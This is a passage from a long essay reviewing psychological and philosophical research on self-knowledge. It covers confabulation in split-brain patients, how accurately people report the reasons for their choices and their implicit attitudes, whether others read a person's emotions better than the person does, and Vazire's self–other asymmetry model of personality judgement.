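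In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

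The snow presumably led him to pick the shovel, but the half of his brain that spoke hadn't seen the snow. Even so, he did not say that he had no idea why he had pointed to the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does, and that it works the same way in everyone.

That is a large conclusion to draw from very few patients. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had lost its connection to the other half, so it may have had to guess at reasons that other people would know. Later work has also complicated the idea that such patients have two separate minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say what had appeared on either side of their view, although they couldn't compare objects across the two sides. The case of P.S. is still good evidence that someone can invent a reason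 without experiencing anything unusual, but it can't show how often people with intact brains do so.

### Wilson's concession

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the processes that produce their judgements and behaviour. They did not question people's knowledge of what they feel, plan or attend to. An acquaintance of theirs thought he had observed such a process. When asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But his uncle's surname was only an intermediate result, and he couldn't say how he had remembered that either.

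However, an intermediate result can itself cause an action. Suppose a woman thinks "it's going to rain" and takes an umbrella because of that thought. She may know nothing about how her brain turned the thought into a movement of her arm, but she knows what she thought, and without that thought she would have left the umbrella at home.

Wilson later conceded cases of this kind. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he wrote that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when their conscious thinking causes it, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such responses. He still held that people can only infer the causes of responses produced by unconscious processes.

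This leaves open how many everyday choices are conscious. Somebody who thinks "I'll take the bigger one" may be announcing a decision she has already reached in some other way, as Carruthers would say of Nadia's silent "Never again". To find out how much people know about their ordinary choices, researchers needed to measure what drove each person's choices and compare it with what that person said.

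### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues did this in five studies with 1,144 people, including the experiment with rental homes. In three of them, participants made the 100 choices, some between homes and some between films. A table set out the nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. The people who chose films then had to watch the trailer of one of their choices, so those choices had a small real consequence.

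Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone uses a full weighted sum, as in the model of the tenant's choices between flats. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts:

- relying on a single attribute;
- giving every attribute that matters the same weight;
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and ignoring by how much.

People can combine some of these shortcuts, which makes six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each participant's choices. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, so the older studies had probably measured many people's accuracy against the wrong model.

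Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and whether they had used each shortcut. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. In the other two studies, paid, matched observers tried to estimate the weights of people who had chosen homes or films.

| Choices | Choosers analysed | Mean correlation, choosers | Mean correlation, observers |
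|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | no observers |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The choosers beat the observers by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films. They were also more likely to identify the whole method correctly. Between 35% and 47% of choosers did so, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of it and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean prediction of 0.32. However, the specialists predicted almost exactly how many people would identify their whole method.

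About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Excluding these people lowered the mean correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants' knowledge of which attributes they had ignored doesn't explain the accuracy either, since accuracy remained high when the researchers left out attributes that participants said they had given almost no weight.

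Behind the averages, accuracy varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of their own insight didn't predict how accurate they would be. Asking people whether they are good at introspection is therefore not a reliable way to identify those who know their own reasons.

The task may also have made self-knowledge unusually easy. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that making 100 or more choices tires people and may push them towards relying on one attribute, which they might not do in everyday life. Their method uses 14 choices, each among three homes. People who used several attributes were still accurate, which partly relieves this worry. But Morris and colleagues acknowledge that real homes don't come with their attributes listed in a table, and that an influence may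 be harder to notice when nobody has named it.

The researchers in the homes study also didn't ask about influences like the position of the stockings. They randomised which home appeared on the left and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant with a milder preference for the right-hand side could have stayed in the study and scored well without knowing about that preference. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people notice a cause they would never have considered, while Morris and colleagues tested whether people know how much they relied on causes in plain view, and people can be bad at the first and good at the second.

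### What else the choosers might have known

The choosers had some information that the observers lacked, but this could have been memories of earlier choices or private theories about themselves. Morris and colleagues found no effect of experience. They also reasoned that if choosers relied on theories shared by people of their background, observers of a similar background should have guessed better, but similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in observers' accuracy. It is therefore unlikely that choosers relied on theories common to a demographic group, though each could still have relied on theories of their own.

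A third possibility is that the choosers remembered what they had been doing. Someone who looked at the kitchen first every time, or told herself after ten trials to "just go for size", would have an excellent basis for her report. Nisbett and Wilson would say that she had private knowledge of her attention and intentions but had not observed the process of choosing. Carruthers could say that she interpreted her own inner speech. The example also fits Wilson's concession, if the rule she gave herself guided her later choices.

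These explanations matter for theories of introspection, but much less for someone deciding whom to ask. An estate agent who wants to know how much a client cares about the kitchen should ask the client, whether her answer comes from an inner monitor or from remembering what she looked at. The source of her answer would matter if something changed her choices without her noticing. Morris and colleagues propose testing this with subtle visual cues that alter how people weigh the attributes. If people could report the change, neither memory nor a private theory would easily explain how. If they couldn't, they would seem to be accurate only about influences they had consciously considered.

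### Motives people would rather not have

People have little reason to deceive themselves about kitchens. In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and colleagues used a similar approach to study motives that do affect a person's self-image. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences revealed by their choices. Only some of the motives concerned benefits to other people.

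Participants' reports closely matched their choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers changed participants' social preferences, the reports changed accordingly. This makes it less plausible that participants relied on a fixed theory of themselves ("I'm a generous person"), which should have kept their answers the same. It doesn't rule out that they noticed how their choices had changed.

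The researchers also found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others. So a person can know her motives better than an observer does on average and still be unreliable about the motive that embarrasses her. Since observers were less accurate overall, a listener who suspects this bias would do better to adjust her report than to ignore it.

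### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

People may find it hard to report some causes of their behaviour even when they want to be honest. Psychologists call an attitude implicit if it shows in quick reactions rather than in what a person says she thinks. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "old" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" is scored as having a negative implicit attitude to old people. Many researchers have defined such attitudes as unconscious.

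In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores for five social groups before they took the test. People were surprisingly good at predicting which groups they would react to more or less favourably. Later studies found similar results for other topics. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a mean correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual scores for baked goods, with a median of 0.59. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked people to predict five scores for gender stereotypes. Each person's predictions fitted their own scores better than other people's predictions or the typical pattern did, so people weren't relying only on common knowledge about stereotypes.

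Philosophers have disagreed about what such results show. *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses Jules Holroyd's view that people know their implicit attitudes only by inferring them from their behaviour. It raises the objection that nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet, so predicting it successfully may require something more direct. This objection seems weak, because a man who has always flinched at dogs can predict from memory alone that he will flinch at the next one.

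In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) removed that kind of memory by giving participants new attitudes, with no long history of reactions to draw on. Across four studies with 4,448 people, they pushed participants' implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. A participant who guessed her implicit attitude from her explicit one would get it wrong, while one who could detect the implicit attitude itself should get it right.

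People's predictions were mostly no longer accurate. In some cases the predictions had no relation to their scores. In others, only people whose implicit and explicit attitudes happened to agree predicted their scores accurately. This suggests that people in the earlier studies had mostly inferred their implicit attitudes from their opinions and past reactions. Hahn could reply that a long-standing dislike may produce a pang that a person can feel, while an attitude that is a few minutes old may be too faint to feel. The earlier studies can't show whether this is true, because a pang and a good inference would have led to the same predictions.

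The agent still has an advantage over most observers in knowing why she acted, because she has more evidence from her own past to infer from. But an observer with the same evidence might do as well.

### Drivers people can report

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and few other plausible causes are present. A man hit by a stranger, for example, will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Morris and colleagues went further by showing that people often know *how much* each of several plausible causes mattered to them, and know it better than someone who has watched all their choices. This is hard to explain if people rely only on commonly held theories about why people act.

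People are much worse at reporting causes that don't look like reasons. Nisbett and Wilson give as examples the order in which a person sees things, comparison with whatever she saw just before, other people's posture and tone of voice, and things that failed to happen, such as a friendly greeting. They add that people look for large causes of large effects. In one study, insomniacs blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated bedroom. A person may notice all these things without suspecting that they affected her.

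The tenant who signed for a flat could therefore probably say whether rent had mattered more to her than light, if she had thought about both. But she might not know that she liked the flat partly because she saw it straight after a dreadful one. Her sister, who also knows about the dreadful flat, would probably also say that the tenant liked the light. Neither of them could discover the effect of the viewing order by thinking harder about this one decision. A letting agent who had shown the same flat to hundreds of people in different orders could learn about that effect by comparing how often they took it, and so would know something about the tenant's choice that she and her sister did not.

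## Do people learn what they feel from others?

The letting agent needed hundreds of viewings to learn something the tenant didn't know about herself, but a wife may need only one look at her husband. In Schwitzgebel's case of the dishes, his wife saw anger in his face, but he found none when he looked inward. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) uses the case to support a general claim about introspection.

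Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people know the causes of what they do. Schwitzgebel goes further and thinks that most people are poor judges even of what they are experiencing at the moment, and that careful reflection doesn't fix this.

### Whether he was angry

The case supports Schwitzgebel's view only if he felt angry while he was looking for the anger. He says he may not have been boiling inside, but there was plenty of angry feeling to find if he had known how to look. His evidence is that he is usually wrong in such situations, presumably because he has often admitted an hour later that his wife was right. But a later admission is also a self-report, and her remark may have influenced it.

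His anger may instead have been unconscious. He might have banged the plates and answered curtly without feeling anything in particular. His wife would then have known better than he did that he was angry, though he would have been right that he didn't feel angry. His only mistake would have been to conclude that he wasn't angry.

He may also have felt something and misnamed it, for example by taking a tight jaw and a wish to be left alone for tiredness. If so, he made the kind of mistake that worried William James, and his wife corrected how he classified a feeling that only he had.

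Perhaps her remark made him angry, since people often dislike being told that they seem angry. It would then have been false when she made it and true a moment later. His introspection would still have been mistaken unless the anger began after he had finished looking for it.

Or she may have been wrong. People also frown when concentrating on a burnt pan, and a man who regards his wife as the expert on his moods may accept her account too easily.

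Schwitzgebel considers that his anger may have been unconscious or mislabelled, and asks why he couldn't also make a more direct mistake about what he feels. Perhaps he could, but that doesn't show that he did at the sink. A video of his face from before his wife spoke would help show whether her remark caused the anger, and a heart monitor might show that he was agitated. Neither could distinguish anger he didn't feel from anger he felt but overlooked. That would take an independent measure of his experience, and the calibration problem is that nobody has one.

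He grants that the conditions weren't ideal, since his self-image and lack of calm coloured his judgement, but he replies that such distortions are probably present whenever people judge their own emotions. This is a good reply for practical purposes, because if a man can introspect anger only when he doesn't mind being angry, his wife has little reason to rely on his denials.

### The wider case against introspection

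Schwitzgebel also asks his readers general questions about emotion. Does joy always feel the same? Is it in the head or in the chest? Is there anything more to it than bodily feelings? Most people can't answer as easily as they could say how many wheels a car has. He thinks they are unsure what the experience itself is like, rather than merely short of words, as someone might be who can see exactly which shade of orange a car is but can't name it.

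These questions cast more doubt on people's descriptions of their feelings than on their knowledge of which feeling they have. A man may be unable to describe his sister's nose and still recognise her at once. Similarly, a woman may know that she is joyful without knowing whether she feels the joy in her chest.

Schwitzgebel's examples from vision are easier to check. Many people believe they see a wide stretch of their desk in sharp detail all at once. Daniel Dennett's test is to stare straight ahead while slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. People are surprised by how close to the centre it has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye sees fine detail only in an area about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suspects people overestimate this area because they look straight at each object as they ask themselves whether it is clear. He admits that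 the card test alone shows only what people can make out, not what their experience is like.

More careful introspection might settle such questions. To find out, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt sampled a person's experiences and examined her reports in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurlburt remained optimistic about introspection afterwards and Schwitzgebel remained sceptical.

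### Good evidence, badly used

In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that introspection is as unreliable as Schwitzgebel says, but denies that this puts it on a par with perception. He distinguishes brute errors from basing errors. A brute error is a false belief that is properly based on good evidence, such as the belief that there is a vase on the table when one is looking at a perfect hologram of a vase. A basing error is a false belief that is not properly based on good evidence, as when patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind, believe that they can see.

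Smithies argues that perception can lead to mistakes through misleading evidence or through basing errors, in which a person doesn't base her belief properly on her evidence, but that introspection allows only basing errors. His reason is that a person's evidence that she is having an experience is the experience itself. She can have visual evidence of a vase when there is no vase, but she can't have this inner evidence of anger without feeling angry.

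On this view, if Schwitzgebel felt angry while washing up, he had all the evidence he needed and failed to use it, perhaps because he likes to think he doesn't mind the chore. His wife judged his feelings better than he did, although she had only his face and manner to go on.

Smithies acknowledges that reliabilists would reject his argument. They hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process, so they would say that a man who regularly overlooks his anger has no special justification for beliefs about it. But even if Smithies is right, the advantage he describes belongs to an ideal reasoner. He accepts that by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, a person who can't settle a question about his experience may do best to suspend judgement. His theory therefore doesn't help a listener choose between Schwitzgebel's denial and his wife's remark.

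### Revealing, shaping and creating a feeling

A remark such as "you seem angry" may reveal a feeling the person already has. It may also shape a feeling, by giving a name and a direction to a vague discomfort that could have turned into something else, or it may create a new feeling.

We can distinguish these possibilities by asking how Schwitzgebel would have felt if his wife had said "you seem tired" instead. If he was already angry, he would have stayed angry, at least for the moment, whether or not he knew it. If he was only vaguely uncomfortable, he might have come to feel tired. If her remark about anger created the anger, he would have carried on washing up in a good mood.

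The first case is the only one in which she knew something about his feelings that he didn't. In the other cases, he may truthfully say "yes, I'm furious" a minute later, but that doesn't show that she had detected any fury.

The difference is hard to see in ordinary life because people respond to all three kinds of remark by agreeing. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists clarifying vague emotions among the possible benefits of sharing meaningful experiences. A patient who leaves a session with a clear word for her feeling may have discovered what she had felt all along, or may have settled on one of several words that fitted equally well.

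### Checking observers against something other than a report

To show that observers can reveal a feeling, researchers need to compare their judgements with something other than the person's own word. But the best-known tests of how well people read each other treat the person's own account as the right answer. In a method developed by the psychologist William Ickes, a person watches a recording of a conversation she has just had and writes down what she was thinking and feeling at particular moments. An observer then watches the recording and guesses what she wrote. An observer who spotted anger that she had missed would lose marks for it.

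In 1983 Jens Asendorpf and Klaus Scherer gave male students a free-association task that was likely to make them anxious. Some of the students were "repressors", who score low on questionnaires about anxiety but high on a measure of defensiveness. The repressors reported little anxiety during the task, but their heart rates were high and their faces looked anxious. A stranger's judgement of their anxiety, based on their faces, would have matched their heart rates better than it matched their reports.

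This is the right kind of evidence for the claim that others can see a feeling a person denies. But the repressors may have known they were anxious and preferred not to say so. Heart rate also rises with effort and excitement, so it is a poor guide to which emotion someone has. The study also didn't test whether a partner, friend or therapist who knows the person's habits would have done better than a stranger. Research on reading momentary feelings can't answer that question because it has mostly relied on self-report as the criterion.

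### How babies might learn what they feel

In 1996 the psychologists György Gergely and John Watson proposed that people first learn to recognise their emotions from the adults who look after them. On their theory, a newborn has emotions but isn't yet aware of them as distinct states of her own. She learns much as a patient does in biofeedback, where watching one's heart rate on a screen can teach one to notice, and to some extent control, something one couldn't sense before. The process has four steps:

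1. A baby becomes upset, and her heartbeat, muscles and face change together.
2. Her father makes a sad face in return, but exaggerates it, so that it doesn't look like sadness of his own.
3. She notices that this peculiar face tends to appear when she is upset and not at other times.
4. She learns to group together the inner signs that go with the face, and can eventually recognise the state when nobody is mirroring it.

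The father's exaggeration matters because a realistic sad face might frighten the child by suggesting that he was upset too. The theory also explains how a child might grow up mistaking her anger for tiredness if her parents regularly responded to it that way.

Gergely and Watson drew on evidence that babies notice which events depend on their own movements. Watson and Lorraine Bahrick had shown five-month-olds live video of their own kicking legs alongside video that didn't match their movements. The babies looked longer at the mismatched video, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Step 3 requires an ability of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show that babies use it to learn about their emotions. A direct test would be unethical, because it would mean depriving some babies of mirroring to see how this affected their self-knowledge years later. Comparing families is less conclusive,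 because parents who mirror their babies more may also talk to them more, or pass on different genes.

If the theory is right, caregivers reveal to babies emotions the babies already have and teach them to detect those emotions themselves. This wouldn't make observers better judges of adults' emotions than the adults themselves. A child may learn about her anger from her father's face, but twenty years later she can use inner signs he has never had access to.

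### The injection and the cheerful actor

Adults may also take cues from other people when they don't know why their bodies are reacting. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and a belief about what caused it. On this theory, if a man's heart is pounding and he doesn't know why, the mood of the people around him may determine whether he feels happy or angry.

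Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told 184 male students that they were studying how a vitamin affects eyesight, then injected most of them with adrenaline and the others with a placebo. They warned one adrenaline group that their hearts would pound and their hands might shake, told a second nothing about side effects, and misled a third by predicting numb feet and itching. Each student then waited with an actor, who either played about cheerfully or became furious over an insulting questionnaire.

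The students rated how happy and how angry they felt, and the researchers subtracted the second rating from the first, which gave a score from −4 to 4. These are the averages for students who waited with the cheerful actor:

| Injection and warning | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Adrenaline, false side effects | 1.90 |
| Adrenaline, no side effects mentioned | 1.78 |
| Placebo | 1.61 |
| Adrenaline, true side effects | 0.98 |

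As the theory predicts, students who could blame the injection for their pounding hearts were less cheerful than those who had no explanation. But students given a placebo were almost as cheerful as those with no explanation, so the adrenaline may have added nothing. Even the students who waited with the angry actor described themselves, on average, as more happy than angry.

Replication Index's blog post *Schachter and Singer (1962)* (2019) quotes Schachter's admission, from a follow-up with Ladd Wheeler, that the differences between adrenaline and placebo were of borderline significance at best. In the follow-up, people received adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative and then watched a film while observers rated how amused they looked. The average ratings were in the predicted order, but the adrenaline group did not look significantly more amused than the placebo group.

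In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the experiment with the cheerful actor, using two doses of adrenaline. Neither dose made people more cheerful than a placebo did. In the same year, Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of injections to produce unexplained arousal. She found that people tended to feel bad whichever mood the actor displayed.

Replication Index concludes that the theory never had any empirical support. That is slightly too harsh, because the warning about side effects did make a difference in the original study. But the experiments are poor evidence that companions can turn arousal into whichever emotion they show.

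### Hearing oneself sound happy

In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used people's own voices instead of an actor. According to The World's *New research reveals how our own voice influences our moods* (2016), about 100 people rated their emotions before and after reading a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones. Software altered the voices they heard to sound happier, sadder or more afraid.

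Only 14% of the participants noticed that their voices had been altered. Their moods shifted towards the emotion in the altered voice, and their skin conductance, which depends on how much a person sweats, also changed. Aucouturier and colleagues think this supports Bem's theory that people learn about themselves partly in the same way they learn about others.

The researchers chose the tone of each voice, so it carried no information about how the reader already felt. If the tone had any effect, it must have created or altered a mood rather than revealed one. The skin measurements make it less likely that the voice changed only people's *judgements* of their moods, as the sight of the soup may have changed people's judgements of their hunger. But sweating can't show whether somebody is happy or afraid.

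Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers’ own emotions when they are self-attributed*, tested what happens when people notice that software is altering their voices. Forty-eight people read 36 short scenarios aloud, such as receiving good or bad news, talked about how they would feel, and rated that feeling from very negative to very positive. The software made their voices sound happier or sadder, or left them unchanged. It switched between these settings after every four scenarios, which made the manipulation easier to notice, and 17 people noticed it.

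Among the other 31, a happier voice made the ratings slightly more positive than an unaltered voice, by 0.16 standard deviations, about a sixth of the typical spread in a person's own ratings. A sadder voice didn't make the ratings more negative, but it made people less sure of them. Among those who had noticed the trick, the altered voice had no detectable effect on the ratings or on how sure people were of them. About half of the people who hadn't noticed still adjusted their pitch to compensate for the change, as if some part of the speech system had registered it, and when they did, the happier voice no longer affected their ratings.

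These groups were small, and people only imagined the feelings they rated. Still, the results suggest that a voice affects how people feel only when they think it is their own. A friend's "you sound cheerful" is different, because the listener knows it is someone else's opinion and can reject it. Neither experiment shows that such a remark would change anyone's mood.

### Posing a smile

Many psychologists have claimed that facial expressions affect feelings too. In a 1988 experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, than while holding it between their lips. *Kinds of Replication* describes a later attempt to repeat this in 17 experiments with 1,894 participants, which found no detectable difference.

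For *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) brought together supporters and critics of the hypothesis to design a better test. They recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries and told them that the study was about movement and arithmetic. Participants held a happy expression and a neutral one for five seconds each. Some copied a photograph of an actor, some moved particular facial muscles, and some used a pen to form the expression. Everyone rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each pose. The main analysis covered only 1,504 people, largely because 46% of participants showed some awareness of what the researchers were testing.

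Copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 points compared with a neutral face, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. The pen raised it by only 0.04, which could easily have been chance. Smiling raised happiness about as much whether or not people were looking at pleasant pictures, so it could apparently start a little happiness as well as strengthen it. Averaged across the three methods, smiling had about as large an effect as the pictures.

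People who seemed more aware of the researchers' aim showed larger effects, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted. But the effect also appeared in people who showed no awareness of the aim, so that can't be the whole explanation. Some may have noticed that they were smiling and inferred that they were happy, while in others the movement may have affected the feeling more directly. Coles and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they measured happiness only by asking people.

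There is less evidence about anger. In *Smile, You'll Feel Better* (Kravljaca and Stanley, 2024), young and older adults rated themselves angrier and less happy while posing an angry face than beforehand. People who are asked to look angry and then say how angry they feel can probably guess what the researcher expects. But if the effect is real, Schwitzgebel's scowl may have helped make him angry, and his wife may have seen a cause of his anger as well as a sign of it.

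The experiments with voices and faces show that people's own behaviour can affect their feelings. They don't test whether an observer of that behaviour can identify a person's feelings more accurately than the person can.

### Kate and her therapist

Deferring to an observer can make self-knowledge worse. Kate, for example, wrongly believes her therapist, who tells her that she distrusts her mother. Schwitzgebel had better reasons to defer to his wife, who could see his face and who he thinks has usually been right about his temper. Kate's therapist may never have seen her with her mother, and people in therapy tend to talk about their complaints rather than their ordinary weeks. Trust is also a lasting attitude that shows in what a person does. If Kate tells her mother her secrets and happily leaves her children with her, that behaviour is evidence against the therapist's claim, and Kate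 could use it without introspection.

Because she defers to him, he also can't tell from her agreement whether he is right. Suppose he tells 100 patients what they feel about their mothers, and he is right about 60. If they all believe him, all 100 will agree with him, including the 40 he is wrong about. He would learn more if he wrote down his opinion and asked each patient for hers before telling her what he thought.

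The therapist was wrong to say that Kate distrusts her mother, but his claim could become true. If Kate starts to hide things from her mother, her mother may notice and become colder, and in a year Kate may really distrust her. The therapist would then seem to have revealed a feeling that he had helped to create. Kate could no longer settle the question by saying what she feels, and anyone who wanted to know whether the distrust came first would have to find out how she treated her mother before he spoke.

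## Who better predicts what a person is like and will do?

Personality psychologists look for evidence like Kate's past treatment of her mother. They ask a person what she is like, ask people who know her the same questions, and see whose answers better fit something independent of both, such as recorded behaviour, a test score or a later event.

### Choosing a yardstick

W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, gives two main signs that a judgement of someone's personality is right: other judges agree with it, and it predicts what the person does. If a student, her parents and her friends all call her conscientious, she probably is. If she then arrives on time for almost every class over three semesters, that is even more likely. When she and her friends disagree, we can only tell who is right by checking whose judgement better predicts her behaviour.

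The choice of behaviour can favour one side, however. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, review a study in which participants and people close to them predicted events in the participants' lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. The participants were more accurate, but the researchers judged accuracy by the participants' own reports six months later. Someone who thinks he is funny will probably both predict and remember few failed jokes.

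In laboratory studies, where researchers watched the behaviour themselves, other people tended to predict it better than the person did. In one, acquaintances' descriptions correlated 0.44 on average with how people behaved, compared with 0.28 for the people's own descriptions. In another, strangers who had seen someone only briefly predicted outgoing behaviour better than that person did (0.65 against 0.39). But people may behave unusually in a laboratory, so neither kind of study shows who better predicts behaviour in ordinary life.

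### Four days with a recorder

Vazire and Mehl therefore recorded people in their daily lives. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can say how often they do 25 everyday things, and how often someone they know well does them. The residents expected people to be more accurate about themselves on everything except laughing, where they expected almost no difference.

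Next, 80 students rated how much they did each of the 25 behaviours compared with the average person. Friends, parents and romantic partners supplied 182 ratings of the same students. Each student then spent four days wearing a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, producing about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants listened to them and noted whether the student was, for example, laughing, on the phone or in class. The researchers had to drop or merge five of the behaviours, mostly because the recorder couldn't capture them well.

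The researchers correlated the ratings with how often each behaviour occurred on the recordings. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Self-ratings | Others' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Crying | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Spending time with other people | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
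| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The averages are identical, and the others didn't draw level merely because there were more of them. Ratings from a single friend averaged 0.23.

The differences between behaviours are less certain. Only those for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one were statistically significant, and about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. Arguing also appeared in only 0.2% of recordings. It is still striking that the students judged their own class attendance poorly, since they presumably knew their timetables. Perhaps they rated how often they meant to go.

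Students and observers also knew partly different things. Combining both sets of ratings gave an average correlation of 0.33, higher than either set alone. So the students must have lacked some of their friends' evidence or not used it well.

If anything, the test slightly favoured the students. Many of the observers were parents and friends from home who weren't around during the four days, and the students could have adjusted their behaviour to match the ratings they had just given. But the recorder picked up only what can be heard, which may have favoured friends, since they also learn about someone from the outside.

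### Information and motive

If neither people themselves nor those who know them are better judges overall, it would help to know whom to ask about which trait. Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), which explains differences in accuracy by differences in information and motive.

A person has more information than other people do about her traits that are hard to see. For example, she feels her dread before a speech but can hide it from the audience. Other people have a better view of what she does. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) gives Vazire's example of bullies, who know that they feel insecure and want people to like them. Because they focus on those harmless feelings, they don't see how nasty their behaviour is.

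Motive matters most for traits that people strongly want to have or to lack, which psychologists call evaluative. It is more painful to admit that one isn't brilliant than to admit it about a friend. The model therefore predicts that people are the better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see and fairly neutral, and that others are the better judges of evaluative traits.

To test this, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and had four friends and up to four strangers judge each of them. The participants also took an intelligence test, joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, and gave a filmed two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) explains that coders then looked for signs of anxiety in the films, such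 as nervous hand and mouth movements.

People's own ratings predicted their anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends' ratings did. Friends' ratings better predicted intelligence and creativity. Neither was better for assertiveness and talkativeness, although, according to the essay, Vazire had expected others to do better on visible behaviour.

"Better" here means better at putting people in order. Friends and relatives gave rosier ratings than the people themselves did, but they rated the cleverest people highest. Suppose three people take an intelligence test:

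| | Test score | Friend's estimate | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 115 | 120 |
| Ben | 110 | 125 | 105 |
| Cara | 125 | 140 | 118 |

On average, the friends overestimate the scores by 17 points, while the three people miss their own by only 12. But the friends' estimates correlate almost perfectly with the scores (0.99), and the people's own estimates hardly correlate with them (−0.12). The friends' estimates are therefore better for finding out which of the three is cleverest. Ben's own estimate is a better guide to his score, unless the person asking knows how much friends usually exaggerate and can subtract it.

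In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that some people overestimated their intelligence and others underestimated it, so vanity alone can't explain the errors. Vazire explains them by people's various motives, some of which lower their opinion of themselves. That may be so, but if motives can bias people in either direction, their effects are hard to tell apart from those of ignorance. Vazire and Carlson attribute some blind spots to missing information and others to motivated distortion.

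Schwitzgebel raised a different doubt in a reply to Vazire's essay. People rated themselves before they gave the speech, so someone who had just called herself anxious may have made less effort to hide her nerves. Reversing the order wouldn't help, because she would then rate herself with the speech fresh in her mind. He added that it is harder for people to act cleverer than they are. If he is right, the finding that friends judge a person's intelligence better is more trustworthy than the finding that people judge their own anxiety better.

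Another respondent, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, asked about arrogant people who seem deeply insecure and don't know it. Insecurity is hard to see, which should make people better judges of their own, but it is also embarrassing, which should make others better judges. Vazire replied that the embarrassment matters more, but that strangers and even friends may miss such a trait too, so a spouse is probably the best judge. The philosopher John Doris pointed out that many interesting traits are evaluative. He argued that people who can't tell when their self-knowledge is good should doubt all of it. Vazire cited work by Erika Carlson in which people's confidence in their self-judgements loosely tracked their accuracy. Morris and colleagues found no such link in the study of choices between homes, but they had asked people how insightful they were in general, not how sure they were of a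 particular answer.

Later tests only partly support the model. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people for two days and found that self-ratings and informants' ratings both had some validity for most traits, though the effects were modest. Strangers' ratings had some validity only for extraversion. *Believing in one's abilities* describes a series of studies in which others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, as the model predicts. Contrary to the model, people mostly knew more than others did about their own skill in dealing with other people, even though this trait is desirable and visible to others.

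### Careers, couples and lifespans

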